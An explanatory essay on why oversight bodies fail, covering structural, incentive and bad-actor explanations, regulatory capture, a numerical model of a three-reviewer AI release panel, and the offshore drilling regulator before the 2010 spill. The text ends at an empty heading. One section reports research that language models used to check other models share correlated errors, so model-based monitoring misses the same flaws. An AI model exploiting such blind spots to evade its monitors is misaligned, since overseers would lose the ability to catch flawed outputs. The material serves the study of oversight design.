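# Structural and Incentive-Based Explanations of Governance Failure, and What They Imply for AI Oversight Bodies

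## Three explanations of why an oversight body fails

An oversight body is an organisation, or part of one, whose task is to check the conduct of others and to report, restrain or correct it. Drug regulators, bank examiners and some company boards are examples. Governance failure occurs when such a body does not do its job, whether in one decision or over many years. Economists, lawyers, political scientists and philosophers have offered explanations for these failures, and the explanations suggest different remedies.

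Suppose a country has a safety board of five engineers who must approve every new gas heater before shops can sell it. The board approves a heater that leaks carbon monoxide, and several people die. Perhaps the law gave the board thirty days and no laboratory, so all five engineers read the file carefully and voted yes based only on the manufacturer's own tests, which were run in a well-ventilated room. Or perhaps the board had a good laboratory, but members who rejected a heater could expect a hostile parliamentary hearing and no future job in the industry, while members who approved one faced no consequences. The engineers noticed an odd reading and didn't investigate it. Or perhaps the procedures were sound and nobody was penalized for honest work, but one engineer took a bribe and falsified the leak test.

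The missing laboratory is a structural explanation, in which the failure results from rules, tasks, information or resources and would occur even if the members were honest and gained nothing from it. The hearings and the lost jobs are an incentive-based explanation, in which the failure occurs because ordinary members are rewarded for it or penalized for avoiding it. The bribe is a bad-actor explanation, in which particular people behaved worse than most would have in their place. If nearly every engineer in the country would have taken the money, then catching this one changes little, and the failure is better explained by engineers' pay and how often anyone checks on them.

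Many discussions use only two categories, structure and incentives, but the boundary between them is unclear because whoever designs an oversight body usually sets its rewards as well. The parliament that wrote the heater law also decided who may summon the board's members, what they earn and where they may work afterwards, so the hostile hearings could also be called "structural". Philosophers regularly use the word this way. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, describes Larry and Lisa, a couple with equal talent and experience and no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare, and women in their community earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to cut back her work. Employers come to expect this of women, and the pay gap persists. Haslanger presents the case as a structural explanation,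 but an economist would see it as an explanation from incentives, since every step depends on what pays. *Social structural explanation*, a survey of the philosophical debate, even classifies rational choice theory, in which people pursue their preferences under constraints, as a form of structural explanation.

An investigator can classify the cause of a failure by whether it operates through people, rewards or procedures, regardless of where it came from. Rewards created by a statute, for example, are still rewards. To test each explanation, the investigator can imagine changing the people, the rewards or the procedures and ask whether the failure would persist. If a board with honest engineers missed a leak because it had no laboratory, giving it one would let them find the leak. A second laboratory would not help a board that already has one but whose members are frightened. Real failures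 often have more than one kind of cause.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

The best-known incentive-based account comes from the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that historians and political scientists had already described agencies that served the industries they regulated, but had mostly lacked a theory of why this kept happening. Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. For example, as of 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

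Democracies often fail to stop this, even though the public outnumbers any industry, and some invented figures show why. A proposed rule would cost ten firms $10 million each and give 100 million people $2 each. The costs come to $100 million and the benefits to $200 million, so the rule is worth having. Suppose a $5 million lobbying campaign would be certain to kill it. A single firm could pay for the whole campaign, let the other nine ride free, and still come out $5 million ahead. A citizen stands to lose only $2, which is less than the value of the time it would take to find out that the rule exists. The public could match the firm's $5 million with five cents a head, but no one person's five cents would change the outcome, and people who contributed nothing would still collect their $2 if the rule passed, so only the firms have reason to lobby. Stigler took the point about compact groups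 from the economist Mancur Olson, as the economics publication ProMarket (2021) notes.

In this example the firms block a rule that would have helped the public. Stigler mostly had in mind firms that obtain a rule that hurts the public, such as the oil import quotas, which he estimated cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. In both cases, a politician who refuses the industry makes a determined enemy before the next election and wins almost no gratitude from people who never noticed the issue.

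Stigler's explanation does not require regulators to be corrupt. Economists of his day often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads it regulated, which he thought about as sensible as denouncing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that moral appeals to the commissioners would achieve nothing, and that reformers had to change the commission's political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". He thus diagnosed a problem of incentives but proposed a change in design to fix it, which is one more reason for the definitions to keep diagnosis and remedy separate.

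Stigler's argument has held up better than the evidence he gave for it. He looked at limits on truck weight in the American states in the early 1930s and found them looser where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average railroad haul was longer, so that trucks competed less with trains. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He attributed the pattern mainly to farm and railroad influence. But sparsely populated states would also have long hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set much the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese raise this objection and also point out that, within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the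 barriers to entry that, on Stigler's theory, industries fight to keep. It had also adopted new consumer and environmental rules over industry's protests. Later theorists softened the claim. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 version, the regulator seeks support from every interested group and so never gives the industry all it wants.

Stigler also did not distinguish between legislators and officials. This is a serious gap for the study of oversight bodies, because their members rarely stand for election. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) lists ways the pressure could still reach them. Legislators can write a weak mandate, impose slow procedures on an agency or threaten its budget, and a president can appoint people who dislike its mission. Officials may also be thinking of their own next job. Only some of these routes work through the rewards of the people inside the agency, since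 a weak mandate would cause even a board with entirely good motives to fail.

### What philosophers mean by a structural explanation

The structural tradition's less famous founding text is from 1981, when the philosopher Alan Garfinkel imagined a teacher who announces in advance that a class of fifty will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final paper and gets the A. Haslanger, retelling the example, explains that those qualities aren't enough to explain her grade. Any number of students could have earned an A that way if there were no curve, but Mary got hers because she wrote the best paper. No fact about any student explains why only one got an A, because the grades would have been distributed the same way even if everyone had worked twice as hard.

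Haslanger describes a structure as a whole whose parts constrain one another, and argues that the best explanation of what a part does is sometimes an account of the whole. Such an explanation applies to the office rather than the officeholder, so it still holds when the officeholder changes, and it covers everyone in the same position whatever their history or character. This makes it more stable than a detailed account of what one person thought and did.

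She also borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between the cause that triggers an event and the cause that made the trigger have that effect. When Clyde stands up as the Queen enters, her entrance explains why he stood at that moment, and the etiquette that binds her subjects explains why he stood instead of clapping. With the heater board, a tidy file triggered the approval, and a tidy file was enough because the law let manufacturers write their own files.

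Some philosophers doubt that structures can explain anything except through individual minds. Etiquette, for example, affects what a person does only because that person knows about it. Settling this question matters little for oversight bodies. The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that a social structure can explain an outcome by acting as a causal constraint. On that view, we can examine a rule like any other suspected cause, by asking what would happen without it.

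The character of an oversight body's members may matter little, as a 2009 salmonella outbreak in the United States shows. It officially killed nine people and sickened 700. *Regulatory failure*, a review of academic work on the subject (van der Heijden, 2022), cites the outbreak as a failure of design, because the regulation allowed producers to test the same batch repeatedly until they got a false negative. If, for illustration, a test misses contamination one time in ten and repeated tests are independent, a contaminated batch has a 10 per cent chance of passing a single test, a 65 per cent chance of at least one clean result in ten tests, and an 88 per cent chance in twenty. Producers had an obvious motive to keep testing, but the failure of oversight did not require any motive on the regulator's part, because even an incorruptible inspector who accepted any valid negative result would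 have passed the batch.

### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though readers have long associated it with him. The most careful definition is in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. They say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Weak capture still leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, while strong capture does not. They call it "corrosive capture" when firms get regulation weakened, and observe that most complaints about capture in recent years are of this type, whereas Stigler worried about firms that acquire regulation to keep out competitors.

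Anyone who alleges capture should, on their standard, supply three things:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that critics could show it to be wrong;
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry acted with the intention of bringing the shift about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

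A critic who accuses the heater board of capture would have to state what level of leakage the public interest permits, show that approvals had shifted from that level in the makers' favour, and provide evidence of the lobbying that caused the shift. A single bribe would not be enough, because capture happens repeatedly. The board's lack of a laboratory would not be enough either, unless the heater makers had worked to keep it from having one.

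The standard is strict because Stigler and his followers tended to deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners always finds some. A rule can also protect the public and favour large firms at once. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Peltzman's example of the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, a cost that big established firms bear far more easily than small ones.

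Carpenter and Moss give a letter from 1892 as an example of weak evidence. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because with age it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to capture the commission, though writers have quoted it for decades as proof that they did.

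Almost no case passes the test without dispute. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's intent elusive. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be inferred from statutes that the legislature passed and the courts upheld. This is workable, but it doesn't help when the statute is itself the industry's work.

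Carpenter and Moss accept that their test for capture will miss some real cases. That seems reasonable when the test is used to accuse an industry, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to trust an oversight body. A board can approve dangerous heaters for years without any pressure from manufacturers, so a failure to prove capture does not show whether the board works. Capture is also compatible with the three explanations. It identifies who influenced the board, and that influence may take the form of a weak mandate, career rewards or bribes.

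### Capture without self-interest

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to share the outlook of the people who work in it. The law professor James Kwak named this cultural capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggests that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. This can happen without a bribe or even the hope of a future job, although the movement of staff between regulator and industry (the revolving door) also blurs the sense of who is on which side.

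Kwak's opening case shows how a regulator's outlook could influence a decision. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the federal agency that supervised national banks proposed a regulation that defined late fees as "interest", which freed Citibank from California's law. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won. Kwak does not claim that this was plainly against the public interest, because one can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper. But a regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will accept that argument more easily than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers, even if both want the same thing for the public.

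Experiments support the psychology. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another study, participants offered more money to people who had been given a "star" label after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect given out the labels at random. These results establish that the tendencies exist, but they cannot show that such a tendency influenced any particular regulation. Kwak concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting that regulatory decisions have too many causes and that hardly anyone collects data on which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

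Dependence on information is easier to observe. A regulator usually gets its information about an industry from the firms in it. Shapiro argues that firms dominate the information that reaches agencies, and that this can lead officials who are sincerely trying to protect the public to adopt the policies firms prefer. Mark Calabria, a financial policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, gives an example in ProMarket. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York deals constantly with a small number of large banks known as primary dealers. If one of them is in trouble and asks for help, the Fed may conclude that many other banks need help too. Calabria believes this happened in 2008. His article is an opinion piece, but the mechanism is plausible. Officials who hear mainly from a few banks can misjudge the rest even if they are neither greedy nor friends with the bankers.

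Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to any other kind. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if firms set out to shape regulators' thinking for private gain and the public was harmed as a result. Much of what Kwak describes may therefore not qualify as capture, yet still produce bad oversight.

A shared outlook usually belongs with the structural explanations, since the members are honest and the failure comes from whom they meet and what they read. Some economists, including George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, treat acting in line with one's group as a benefit that people enjoy, like income. On that view a shared outlook is an incentive, but so is nearly everything else. It seems more useful to keep the word "reward" for things that somebody could grant or withhold, such as pay, promotion, a job offer or protection from blame.

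### Two meanings of drift

An oversight body can also be said to "drift", a word that covers two different processes. Bureaucratic drift is an agency's movement away from what its creators wanted, through its own choices. The heater board's engineers might come to care more about fuel efficiency than safety and begin to approve efficient heaters that leak a little. In the late 1980s, the political economy scholars Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed this as a problem of delegation. A legislature cannot watch every decision, so it writes procedures that shape how the agency decides and make departures easy to spot. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, summarises their insight as using process design in place of surveillance. Carpenter and Moss list bureaucratic drift among the innocent explanations that a critic must exclude before alleging capture,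 because an agency can move towards an industry's position without pressure from the industry.

Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same but circumstances change, so the rule ends up achieving something different. It requires no change in anyone's aims. The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the idea to describe American social programmes whose rules stayed much the same while the risks families faced changed. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen later treated drift as one of the standard ways institutions change gradually. If the heater law covers only gas heaters and households switch to ones that burn alcohol, the board can apply the law perfectly and still protect fewer people every year.

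An investigator who suspects bureaucratic drift should therefore examine what the members want and what they chose. One who suspects policy drift should examine when the rule was written and what has happened since. Motives may still matter in policy drift, because firms that profit from an outdated rule have a strong reason to block its revision, but they would block it in the legislature, so replacing the board would accomplish nothing.

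The usual remedies also conflict with each other. Detailed procedures hold officials to their creators' intentions, but the more detailed they are, the less freedom officials have to respond when the world changes. Peterson describes a further drawback, based on a formal model of governments that use AI in administration. Stable, well-documented review criteria make violations easier to catch today, but a later government with worse intentions can use them to learn exactly what will pass.

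## How to tell the explanations apart, with a worked example

The heater story gave the cause of each failure, but an investigator of a real oversight body starts from a bad outcome and has to work back to the cause. The investigator can use three tests, which imagine a change in the people, the rewards or the procedures while leaving the other two unchanged.

- The replacement test puts other people in the members' seats and keeps the rules and rewards. If the failure would stop, that supports a bad-actor explanation. If it would continue, the cause lies in the rules or the rewards.
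- The payoff test changes what members gain or lose by their decisions and keeps the members and procedures. If the failure would stop, that supports an incentive-based explanation.
- The redesign test changes the procedures, tasks or resources and keeps the members and their rewards. If the failure would stop, that supports a structural explanation.

The newcomers in the replacement test should be the people who would ordinarily have got the job. Unusually honest and able people would improve almost any institution, so comparing the real members with them would make almost every failure look like the members' fault.

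### A panel of three reviewers

A model from economics lets us run the tests with numbers. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of people who judge projects, who sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. They compared two firms, either of which could take up a project, with two bureaus that both had to approve it. If each judge accepts a given project with probability p, the pair of firms takes it up with probability 2p − p², and the pair of bureaus with probability p². The firms therefore accept more good projects and more bad ones.

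Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the calculation to a committee of n members that accepts a project when at least k of them approve:

$$h = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

The formula adds the probabilities of exactly k approvals, k + 1 approvals, and so on up to n. The members in this model all want the same thing and differ only in how they judge each project, so any difference in results between two voting rules comes from design alone.

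Suppose three honest reviewers decide whether a company may release each new AI model. Each reviewer catches a flawed model with probability 0.8 and wrongly rejects a sound one with probability 0.1, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve, the panel approves a flawed model only when all three miss the flaw, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, the panel rejects a flawed model only when all three catch the flaw, which happens 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it approves 48.8 per cent of flawed models. The last column of the table below gives the results when rewards favour approval.

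| Approvals needed | Sound models released | Flawed models released, honest reviewers | Flawed models released, rewards favour approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 48.8% | 93.6% |
| Two (majority) | 97.2% | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 21.6% |

The same honest panel releases flawed models about sixty times as often under the loosest voting rule as under the strictest. But the strictest rule, unanimity, also blocks 27 per cent of sound models, so it isn't always the best one. If half the models that reach the panel are flawed, unanimity beats majority rule only when a flawed release does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a sound release does good. If one in ten is flawed, the harm has to be about 23 times the good. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more approvals when it faces a worse mix of projects. Even a well-designed panel will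 release some flawed models, so a single flawed release doesn't show that the panel was badly designed.

Now suppose the company pays each reviewer a bonus when a model launches on time, and each then ignores half the flaws they find. Each reviewer now catches 0.4 of flawed models instead of 0.8, which gives the last column of the table. They would presumably ignore half of their false alarms too, since they can't tell these from real flaws. Under unanimity, the share of sound models released would rise from 72.9 to 85.7 per cent, and a manager who looked only at that figure might think the bonus had worked.

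Release figures alone would not reveal the bonus. Three honest reviewers with poor equipment, who could find only 40 per cent of flaws, would release exactly as many flawed models as the well-equipped panel with the bonus, whatever the voting rule. The reviewers' private notes would distinguish the two panels, because the well-equipped reviewers would have recorded flaws that they never reported. The panels would also respond differently to a pay reform. Under majority rule, abolishing the bonus would cut the share of flawed models that the well-equipped panel releases from 64.8 to 10.4 per cent, while better pay arrangements would not help the other reviewers find flaws they can't see.

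### Running the tests

The worst panel in the table, which needs only one approval and has the bonus in force, releases 93.6 per cent of flawed models. Replacing all three reviewers with ordinary colleagues would not change this rate, because the bonus would influence them too. Abolishing the bonus alone would cut the rate to 48.8 per cent, and requiring unanimity alone would cut it to 21.6 per cent. Both reforms together would cut it to 0.8 per cent.

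Whether the failure "persists" therefore depends on how many flawed releases count as a failure. Neither reform is enough by itself if the public can tolerate only 5 per cent, but either one is enough if it can tolerate 50 per cent. An investigator who sets the standard only after running the tests can get almost any answer.

The redesign test can also mislead, because a new procedure may limit the harm from a problem that the old procedure did not cause. Suppose there is no bonus and the panel uses majority rule, but one reviewer takes bribes and approves everything. The panel releases 36 per cent of flawed models, because only one of the two honest reviewers has to miss the flaw. Requiring unanimity would cut this to 4 per cent, even though majority rule did not cause the bribery. With three honest reviewers, majority rule releases 10.4 per cent of flawed models, so the bribe explains the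 other 25.6 percentage points.

Few real bodies handle enough cases to estimate rates like these. If a panel has faced five flawed models and released none, its reviewers may still be influenced by the bonus. Honest reviewers under a unanimity rule would achieve that record 96 per cent of the time, but reviewers with the bonus would achieve it 30 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from occasions when only one thing changed, such as when every member was replaced but the rules stayed the same, or from an experiment that changes the pay of randomly chosen members.

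### Why blame cannot be divided uniquely

There is usually no single answer to how much of a failure was due to design and how much to incentives, because the split depends on which is changed first. The release rate for flawed models is 0.8 per cent in the best panel, which has unanimity and no bonus, and 93.6 per cent in the worst, which has one approval and the bonus. The difference is 92.8 points. If the approval rule changes first, the rate rises to 48.8 per cent, so the design accounts for 48 points and the bonus for the remaining 44.8. If the bonus is added first, the rate rises to 21.6 per cent, so the bonus accounts for 20.8 points and the design for 72.

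With three reviewers, the gap between the loosest and strictest rules is 3p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one reviewer passes a flawed model. The gap is 48 percentage points when p is 0.2 and 72 when p is 0.6. The extra 24 points come from the combination of a loose rule and lax reviewers, so there is no more reason to attribute them to one cause than to the other.

Averaging the results from the two orders gives 60 points to design and 32.8 to rewards. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value. It is a fair way to share costs, but it adds no information about the panel. Investigators who call a disaster "60 per cent structural" have adopted a similar convention, perhaps without knowing it.

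Starting from the worst panel, restoring unanimity alone would remove 72 points, and abolishing the bonus alone would remove 44.8. These add up to 116.8 points, more than the whole problem, because both reforms would prevent some of the same releases.

### Shared blind spots

The example so far assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah 1991) states this assumption openly, and much of the value of a second opinion depends on it. Suppose instead that all three reviewers trained from the same manual, and that the manual omits one kind of flaw, which occurs in 20 per cent of flawed models. Each reviewer still catches 80 per cent of flawed models, but all three now miss the same ones, so 20 per cent get through under every rule. The unanimity rule previously let through 0.8 per cent, so it now lets through 25 times as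 many, even though no reviewer has become less careful.

Reviewers would probably share only some of their blind spots. If half of each reviewer's misses come from the manual and half from separate lapses, a rule requiring unanimity releases 10.1 per cent of flawed models. Adding more reviewers who trained from the same manual could not bring this below 10 per cent. The heater board had the same weakness. Its five engineers all relied on the manufacturer's tests, so their five votes carried little more information than one.

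Blind spots can also make the tests misleading. If the reviewers share all their blind spots, changing the voting rule would achieve nothing, and an investigator might wrongly rule out a structural cause even though giving one reviewer a different manual would help. Likewise, newcomers trained from the same manual would repeat the error, though newcomers from elsewhere might not.

Researchers can measure the problem when the reviewers are AI models. Using one language model to check another is now a default method of AI oversight, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Earlier research on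 human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

Voting may then help very little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Weak models outvoting the best one may explain part of the shortfall. But a majority of 15 independent voters, each right 70 per cent of the time, would be right about 95 per cent of the time, so shared errors probably explain much of it.

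Better models do not seem to solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern for more accurate models, and more overlap between models from the same developer. Mixing models from different families helps somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, which covers 15 models from five families, mixing lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's internal states. That still leaves the reviewers well short of independence.

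### When rules and rewards change together

Both the payoff and redesign tests are still needed even if incentives count as part of structure, because abolishing the bonus on the worst panel gives a different result from changing its voting rule (48.8 per cent against 21.6). The tests are harder to separate when one reform changes both rules and rewards. A lone reviewer who votes no has no effect if one approval is enough, but under unanimity that reviewer stops the launch and can be blamed for it. The new rule may therefore make reviewers less willing to vote honestly, in which case 21.6 per cent is too optimistic. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, models a similar effect in government, where a legislature changes an agency's incentives by changing the structure. If it gives two tasks to one agency, it can make most of the agency's reward depend on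 succeeding at both, which gives the agency more reason to work at each.

Even honest reviewers may apply a different standard under a new rule. Sah points out that people are typically stricter when their approval is final than when it still has to pass another check, so reviewers under a unanimity rule might relax. If each caught 60 per cent of flawed models instead of 80 per cent, the panel would release 6.4 per cent of flawed models instead of 0.8 per cent. An investigator who uses the redesign test should therefore ask what else the new procedure would change, and whether something like a secret ballot could keep the pressure on members constant.

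### Designers have motives too

Bad designs can be deliberate. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, that American agencies are ineffective largely because of the politics of their creation. A new agency's opponents usually have a say in its design, and they "want structures that work against effective performance" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter). They ask for appointments that politicians can control and for procedures that let them appeal and delay. The agency's supporters also do damage, because they fear losing power later and so protect the agency with rigid mandates that they would never choose on technical grounds. One of Moe's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. Labour groups burdened it with awkward provisions to force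 it to act, and business groups obtained a fragmented organisation.

Such designs tend to last. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), observes that people can walk away from a bad business deal but not from an agency their opponents created by law. American lawmaking also offers many points at which to block a bill, so protecting an agency's structure takes much less support than creating it did.

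Moe's argument raises a second question, why the designers chose the rules they did, and the tests can be applied to it separately. Suppose lobbyists persuaded a legislature to let one approval suffice, and three honest reviewers now release 48.8 per cent of flawed models. The reviewers' failure is structural, but the legislature's choice of rule has an incentive-based explanation if most legislators would have given in to the same lobbying. Training or replacing the reviewers would be a waste of effort. Restoring unanimity would work, but the lobbyists who defeated it once would probably fight it again. A loose rule alone does not show that its designer was hostile, because a legislature that expected few flawed models might have chosen it in good faith.

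Opponents can also weaken a body after its creation by choosing who runs it. *Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how Mick Mulvaney came to head the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency he had once sponsored legislation to abolish. According to the article, he moved to cripple it. Most directors would not have done that, so under the replacement test Mulvaney himself seems to be the explanation. But if the president who appointed him wanted a weaker bureau, that president would probably have replaced him with someone who behaved in much the same way. The explanation would then be the president's aims and the rule that let the president choose the director.

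### Whether structural explanations excuse individuals

If anyone in the same position would have done the same thing, it may seem unfair to blame the person who did. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), describes a related difficulty that he calls the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He rejects the two usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole. Instead, he applies two criteria to each person, which are roughly whether their conduct helped cause the outcome (the causal criterion) and whether they acted knowingly and freely (the volitional criterion).

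If all three reviewers approve a flawed model under majority rule, each can truthfully say that the other two would have released it anyway. If that were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for a release that everybody voted for. A common solution counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce the outcome. The first and second reviewers' votes were enough together, but neither was enough alone, so the first reviewer's vote was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two votes. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues more generally that philosophers have been too quick to find cases in which individuals' responsibility does not fully account for an outcome.

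The volitional question separates the honest reviewers from those who responded to the bonus. An honest reviewer who missed a flaw helped cause the release without knowing about the flaw, while a reviewer who responded to the bonus knew about the flaw and approved the release anyway. The replacement test shows that most of the second reviewer's colleagues would have done the same, which explains why the failure keeps happening and why firing one person won't stop it. It does not show that the reviewer could not have refused. Strong pressure can reduce blame, but losing a bonus is fairly weak pressure.

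Thompson considers attention to institutions compatible with personal responsibility. In the essays in *Restoring Responsibility*, he urges readers to think less about the vices of individuals in public life and more about the vices of institutions. But people run institutions, and a manager who learns that the one-approval rule lets through nearly half of all flawed models, has the authority to change it and leaves it in place meets both of Thompson's criteria for personal responsibility, even without having reviewed any models.

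## The US offshore drilling regulator before the 2010 oil spill

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated American offshore drilling until 2010, is a hard case for these tests because there is evidence of misconduct, conflicting duties and political pressure all at once. Interior Secretary James Watt created the agency in 1982, and by its last years it had about 1,600 employees. Its main jobs were to collect what companies owed the government for oil and gas from federal land and waters, to promote offshore development by choosing areas of seabed and selling leases to drill there, and to regulate the safety of the drilling.

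On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and caught fire. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf. A national commission later found many faults in how MMS had regulated drilling. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes a common complaint that MMS left important standards voluntary. MMS began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but companies did not have to follow the resulting standard until after the spill.

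### Gifts, parties and undisclosed jobs

The bad-actor explanation rests on reports that the Interior Department's Inspector General, its internal investigator, issued in September 2008 and May 2010.

The 2008 reports mainly concerned the Royalty in Kind programme between 2002 and 2006, which accepted some royalties as oil and gas instead of money, then sold the fuel on the open market. The programme belonged to the agency's revenue division, which was headquartered in Lakewood, Colorado, and did not regulate offshore safety. According to Carrigan's summary, nine of the nineteen implicated employees had accepted meals, parties, trips or outings such as golf tournaments from the industry. Two admitted brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. Some had not declared outside jobs, and one appears to have deliberately hidden his role in a firm that advised oil companies dealing with the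 programme. Three senior officials in the revenue division also arranged for two of them to receive consulting contracts after retiring.

The 2010 report did concern safety staff, who worked in Lake Charles, Louisiana, one of five district offices that oversaw drilling in the Gulf. They had accepted lunches, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies. The earliest example dated from 2000. The gifts stopped in 2007, about three years before the spill, after the agency's director for the Gulf region accused his own regional supervisor of accepting trips from a drilling company and then writing a letter supporting its $90 million insurance claim for a rig that sank in Hurricane Rita.

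The misconduct was real, but it doesn't explain the spill well. Most of it happened among people who sold oil, and the gifts to inspectors at Lake Charles had ended years earlier. The replacement test also counts against a pure bad-actor explanation. One Lake Charles employee told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, that they had grown up in the same towns, and that some were lifelong friends with industry staff. Ordinary replacements would probably have come from those towns too. Exposing one supervisor seems to have stopped the gifts, but it would not have ended the friendships, so the inspectors may have remained lenient.

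Many people concluded that the industry had captured MMS. A co-chairman of the national commission called it "possibly captured", and both the left-leaning Center for Progressive Reform and the libertarian Cato Institute considered it a clear case. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, accepts that MMS looks captured at first glance. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, the gifts show only that companies were seeking favour. A critic would also have to show that these efforts had moved safety policy away from the public interest.

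### One agency with conflicting missions

Ken Salazar, Interior Secretary at the time of the spill, blamed the agency's design. Within a month of the explosion he announced he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions": leasing, collecting revenue and regulating drilling. Revenue depends on production, which strict regulation slows, so an agency responsible for both revenue and regulation might go easy on drillers. The leasing staff also had reason to want drilling to go ahead. Critics added that Congress let MMS keep part of the money it collected from oil companies, which seemed to give the agency a financial interest in their success.

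Economists have a standard model of how one task can crowd out another. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. In a simplified version, an official spends *x* hours a week on leasing and *s* hours on safety. The official takes pride in both, valuing each hour of either at 30 units, and also receives a bonus of *b* units for each hour of leasing. After subtracting the cost of effort, the official's payoff is:

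$$(30+b)x + 30s - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \gamma xs$$

The number γ (gamma) measures how much harder each hour on one task makes an hour on the other. The official does best by spending s = 30 − γx hours on safety and x = 30 + b − γs hours on leasing, where b is the bonus. If γ is 0.5 and there is no bonus, the official spends 20 hours on each task. A bonus of 15 raises leasing to 40 hours and cuts safety to 10, even though nobody has penalised safety work. If γ is 0, the tasks do not compete, and the official spends 30 hours on safety whatever the bonus.

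Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer who cares about an unmeasured task may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward the measured one, and that it can help to assign measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Salazar's plan resembled the second remedy. MMS could measure royalties and leased acreage, but there was no way to count the blowouts its inspectors had prevented.

This explanation is incentive-based because safety suffers from the reward for leasing, even though the remedy is to redesign the agency. Conflicting missions could also cause a structural failure. Honest staff who gain nothing from neglecting safety may still do poor work if they can't tell which of their agency's goals comes first. Scholars of public administration call this goal ambiguity and have warned about it for decades.

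### A comparison of 144 agencies

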